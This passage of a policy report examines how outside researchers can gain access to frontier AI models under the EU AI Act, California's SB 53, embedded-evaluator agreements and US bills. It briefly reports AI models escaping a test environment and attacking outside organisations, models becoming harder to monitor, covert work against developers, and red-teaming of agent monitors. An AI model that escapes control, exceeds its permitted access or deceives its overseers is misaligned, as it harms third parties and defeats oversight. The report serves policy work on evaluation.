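The Commission gained these powers on 2 August 2026 and has so far used the milder ones. The AI Office still prefers what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff discuss with a company how to improve its practices. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies whose models carry systemic risk received extra questions on Article 55. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

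Two incidents then raised the pressure. Over the summer, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model attacked three outside organisations during testing. On 11 September Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier publicly raised the possibility of restricting, withdrawing or recalling models "in extreme cases", according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). In October the AI Office sent both companies requests for information because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, listed "external evaluation" among the subjects, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews reporting. Her statement is the clearest public sign that the AI Office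 is checking on outside testing, though she did not say which commitments the questions covered.

In November the Commission asked the companies further questions about how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It had therefore not yet demanded access to a model in these two cases.

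The Act may not cover either incident, because it exempts research activities and both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment, while legal experts questioned whether the Act extends that far. A broad reading of the exemption could also weaken the Commission's power over models still in development, which is when companies run many of the tests reported in a system card.

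The AI Office may lack the staff to inspect much. Christoph calls the unit that oversees the most capable models small and cites a recommendation from Pour Demain, a policy group, for at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, Pour Demain, The Future Society, CeSIA and researchers including Stuart Russell complained that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build its own capacity to verify claims such as evaluation results. The researcher in the test case also wants to verify such claims, but the letter does not ask for universities to be given access.

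The AI Office has also begun to define what makes a good evaluator. In July 2026 it presented a draft system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence to experts from 19 organisations. It published its response to their comments on 21 October, with the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Evaluators should know the risk, have the skills to test for it and be free from the company's managerial, financial or operational influence. The experts suggested clearer criteria for scoring financial and management independence, which is difficult to assess when the company being tested may also be paying the evaluator. The system could supply some of the standards that Microsoft found missing in 2025 and make it harder for companies to choose weak or friendly evaluators. But the office describes its views as provisional,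 and companies would still choose their evaluators.

### What the test-case researcher gets

Measure 3.5 offers the researcher the best chance of access. Deceptive behaviour falls under the Code's category of loss of control, so the study fits the Code more easily than platform law. If the company accepted the application, the researcher would get free access to the model, its reasoning text and a version with fewer safeguards. The company could not punish the researcher for an unwelcome result and could normally delay its publication by six weeks at most.

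But the researcher might not get the model described in the system card, because the measure covers the most capable version on the market and the card may describe an earlier snapshot. The duty to provide access also ends when the company retires the model. Measure 3.5 does not entitle the researcher to the prompts, settings and grading rules either. The Code grants that kind of information to evaluators appointed under Appendix 3.5, and the company has no duty to appoint this researcher. If the company rejects the application, the researcher can complain to the AI Office but has no right of appeal.

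Much of the missing information should exist. The Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) requires signatories to keep a detailed description of their evaluations for at least ten years after release, though they don't have to keep the model itself. They must also give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if it asks. The evaluations must be reproducible, which a company can show by having an independent third party repeat them successfully or by releasing its data, code and methods to the AI Office in confidence. The Commission could therefore check the score in the system card and, if the company still had the model snapshot, use Article 92 to run the test again. It would not have to share the result with the researcher.

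## California's SB 53, embedded evaluators and the calls for a mandate, 2024 to 2026

The United States has no federal law that gives outsiders access to frontier models. The best-known state law is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires companies to disclose how far outsiders took part in assessing a model, but not to give outsiders access.

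### What companies must disclose

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. An efficiently trained model can fall below this threshold and still be among the most capable. The duties most relevant here apply only to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk and how they use third parties to assess it. Catastrophic risk roughly means the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, for example by helping to build a weapon or escaping its developer's control.

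With each new frontier model, a large developer must also summarise its risk assessments, their results and the involvement of third-party evaluators. The law firm ZwillGen says a system card can serve as this report. Another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), writes "(if any)" after the evaluators in its summary of the law. A company that used no outside evaluators can comply by reporting that. Davis Wright Tremaine also notes that California's reports are public, whereas similar disclosures under the EU AI Act go to regulators.

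Companies may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that invented its score on a deception test could be breaking the law. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 gives no one the power to test the model to check the score.

There is little public evidence of how well companies have met these duties since January. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a GovAI white paper by Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), quotes two of their frameworks, in which Anthropic promises to use external parties "as appropriate" and OpenAI promises to do so "when available and feasible". Such wording probably satisfies a duty to describe the company's approach, but it commits the company to very little.

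Some companies have given evaluators access that SB 53 does not require. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning text. METR studied whether AI agents working inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. It said the companies had made no redactions important to its conclusions, other than those noted in the report.

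### The audits that California dropped

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required more than SB 53. Passed by the legislature in 2024, it would have made developers of the largest models hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and show the auditor unredacted documents. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. His stated objection was mainly to how the bill singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings, rather than to the audits.

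The next year's bill, SB 53, was amended in committee to require annual audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, because an expert working group had recommended third-party assessments, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The requirement would have started only in 2030, to give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. The August draft that Stanford Law School (2025) analysed still had a section on audits, but the amendments of 5 September removed it. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

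The reason for the change is unclear. A shortage of auditors does not convincingly explain it, because the draft already gave the auditing industry more than four years to grow. The sponsors may have wanted to avoid a second veto, but that is a guess. The audits would not have given the researcher in the test case any access.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also relies on published frameworks and incident reports. Illinois's SB 315, which Charnock and colleagues list among existing regulatory requirements, brings back the annual independent audit. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), describes the idea behind SB 53 as trusting companies to manage risks while public bodies verify their claims. It concludes that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

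### Employee-like access, by invitation

While lawmakers relied on disclosure, a few evaluators gained much deeper access through agreements with companies. The main argument for such access came from the summer's incidents. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) pointed out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face because it arose much earlier in development. Outsiders need to see how a company trains, uses and monitors its models internally to assess that kind of risk.

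The first trials were small. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not query the model involved, and had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

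In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, promised embedded evaluation. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff had employee-like access, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Unlike a bank, Anthropic chose its examiner. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, and its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. The arrangement has already produced at least one report that was awkward for the company. METR's November report on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up the development of new models caused concern among safety researchers, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

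On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, each with its own task. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies models' internals, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers but will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

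Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models covertly work against their developers. They can see selected unreleased models, training data and monitoring records, and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, even when it is evidence for their conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

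Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has the task closest to the test case. It will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail. Its staff will see transcripts from earlier tests and the reasoning text of a handful of models, at least one of them internal. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce can report what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

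Transluce controls its report, but it cannot publish results about internal-only models, and OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information", a phrase that could cover almost anything an embedded evaluator learns. The unredacted report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so OpenAI's overseers will see the findings even if the public does not. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the principles OpenAI published in September include time to fix problems before assessors publish, which could delay publication.

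Transluce denies that its access is "employee-like". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. That may happen, since Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027. But Altman had promised employee-like access in September, and nobody outside the company can enforce that promise.

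### Who is asking for a law

The best-supported demands came in an open letter of 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Transluce founded and chairs the forum, a network of evaluation groups. The signatories, who include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, ask companies to admit several independent organisations, give them the same access as a highly privileged employee, and protect them from lawsuits and loss of funding if their findings are unflattering. Evaluators would keep editorial control, and companies could make only time-limited redactions, for reasons such as security, privacy and intellectual property.

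The letter calls for such conditions to be "increasingly standardized, codified, and enforced", which could mean a law or an industry standard. It also asks companies to give broader access to independent researchers, who are not replaced by embedded evaluation.

Apollo and GovAI also start with voluntary action. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that companies make specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or disprove. GovAI's white paper recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and an explanation whenever a company refuses a request for information. Serious, unresolved concerns would go to the company's board and, once the practice has matured, to a government body. Both proposals concern specialist organisations working inside a company, so they would rarely cover a university researcher who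 wants to check a single result.

*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), from the centre-left American think tank Third Way, calls for a law barring the public release of any frontier model until a review has found it safe. The reviewer could be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, or government-licensed private auditors. Sexton wants the evaluations to be as transparent as practicable, but does not propose any access for academics.

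A 2025 position paper by Upadhyay and colleagues, *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models*, takes the opposite approach. It would require large companies to publish small models that are trained like their frontier models and distilled from them, meaning trained on their outputs. Anyone could study the small models, including their internals, while the frontier models stayed closed. This would cost little and help many researchers, especially those developing new methods. It would not settle the test case, because a small model might lack the capacity for deception that the test measures.

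### How independent the evaluators are

Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who writes on science and technology, doubts that the leading evaluators are independent enough for any of these roles. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes groups that share board members, hire from AI companies and depend on a small circle of donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that has funded much AI safety research. A sequel, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), argues that the employment check in AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for evaluators, misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. It also argues that the standard lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

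Such ties do not show that any particular finding is wrong, and METR's November report suggests that an evaluator with close connections to the industry can still publish bad news. Bak-Coleman's point about future access is harder to answer, because evaluators who hope to be invited back have a reason to be gentle even if they disclose their ties. A legal right to return would remove that reason, since the company could no longer decide whom to invite back. This may be the best argument for having a public authority choose at least some of the outsiders, as under Article 40.

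### The case against compulsion

In May 2026, when the White House was considering a review system for new models, *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) argued that the president probably had no legal authority to impose one. The most promising statute was the Defense Production Act of 1950. President Biden had used it in 2023 to require AI testing, in an order that President Trump later rescinded. The Act lets a president prioritise defence contracts, support the production of critical goods and gather information from industry. Ball and Frazier found that forcing a company to hand over a model did not fit neatly under any of these powers.

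They proposed that CAISI test models for two or three weeks before release, with companies taking part voluntarily. If it found a serious risk of cyberattacks, the federal cybersecurity agency could help hospitals, local governments and others prepare. Companies would have good reason to agree, because an attack after an untested release would be a public disaster for them and cooperation might keep a mandatory system "off the table". The leading companies were already giving CAISI access to their models.

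On 3 August the White House announced that it had finalised a voluntary testing framework, but it did not publish the document or the measures the tests would use (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). A secret framework may give the government timely warning, but it does not help anyone outside government check a company's claims.

The legal argument is convincing, but it limits only what the president can do alone, and Congress could still pass a statute. Frazier's signature on the AI Evaluator Forum's letter shows that someone can doubt the president's power to compel testing and still want demanding standards for evaluators. Ball has since joined OpenAI.

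Sexton replies that companies can quit voluntary testing at any time and that CAISI's $15 million budget is too small for systematic work. Third Way's main example is Anthropic's model Fable 5. On 12 June 2026 the government used an export control directive to suspend access to the model after another company told officials about a way around its safeguards. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had changed. Sexton concludes that the choice is between a predictable legal process and improvised orders. Critics of government power could conclude instead that officials would misuse a formal veto too. Neither conclusion is an argument against a right for researchers to test and publish, because that right would not let anyone block a release.

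Companies' practical objections concern secrets, cost and competence. Embedded evaluators may come across secrets unrelated to their task or find evidence that exposes a company to lawsuits. GovAI's white paper replies that a company can supervise people on its premises more closely than remote testers, keep them away from unrelated work and require a cooling-off period before they join a competitor. These measures are sensible, but the trials so far involved too few people to show how well the measures would work in a large programme or what such a programme would cost.

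The shortage of qualified evaluators, which Microsoft raised against the EU's Code, is a stronger objection. California's lawmakers took it seriously enough to delay their proposed audits until 2030, and METR and Redwood struggled with the volume of material at OpenAI. But the shortage is a better reason to phase in a duty than to have none, since evaluation groups will find it hard to grow if companies can cancel their access. The objection also applies less to the researcher in the test case, whose task is to repeat one documented experiment.

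### Bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026 and introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Both proposals would create licensed auditors, called independent verification organisations, which AI companies would pay to check their safety claims and procedures. Under the FRONTIER Act, an organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. Sexton worries that auditors paid by the companies could approve their claims without proper scrutiny, and complains that neither proposal requires anyone to decide whether a model is safe before it is released.

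In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Dropping the licence would make it easier for new evaluators to start work, but would remove a public check on whether they are competent and independent. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite that part.

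### The next workshop, and the test case in America

The EU may be the first to turn these voluntary arrangements into official guidance. On 27 November the AI Office invited experts to an online workshop on embedded evaluation in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* covers whether evaluators should see internal-only models, training data and incident records, and who should settle disputes over the scope of an assessment. It also covers the grounds on which a company might redact or delay a report, for how long, and whether the report should reveal that a redaction affects its conclusions. The office particularly welcomes proposals from people who have carried out embedded evaluations or are about to. That preference is reasonable, but it makes the terms companies have already granted the likely starting point for the guidance.

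If SB 53 covers the model in the test case, the company must publish summaries of its risk assessments and disclose how far outsiders took part. American law gives the researcher no right to the snapshot, the prompts or the transcripts, and the researcher cannot sue if the score looks wrong. SB 53 protects employees who report safety violations, so an employee who knew the score was false would be in a better legal position than an outsider who suspected it. If the system card came from OpenAI, Transluce may examine the same test during its six weeks there, and the researcher could read whatever Transluce is able to publish.
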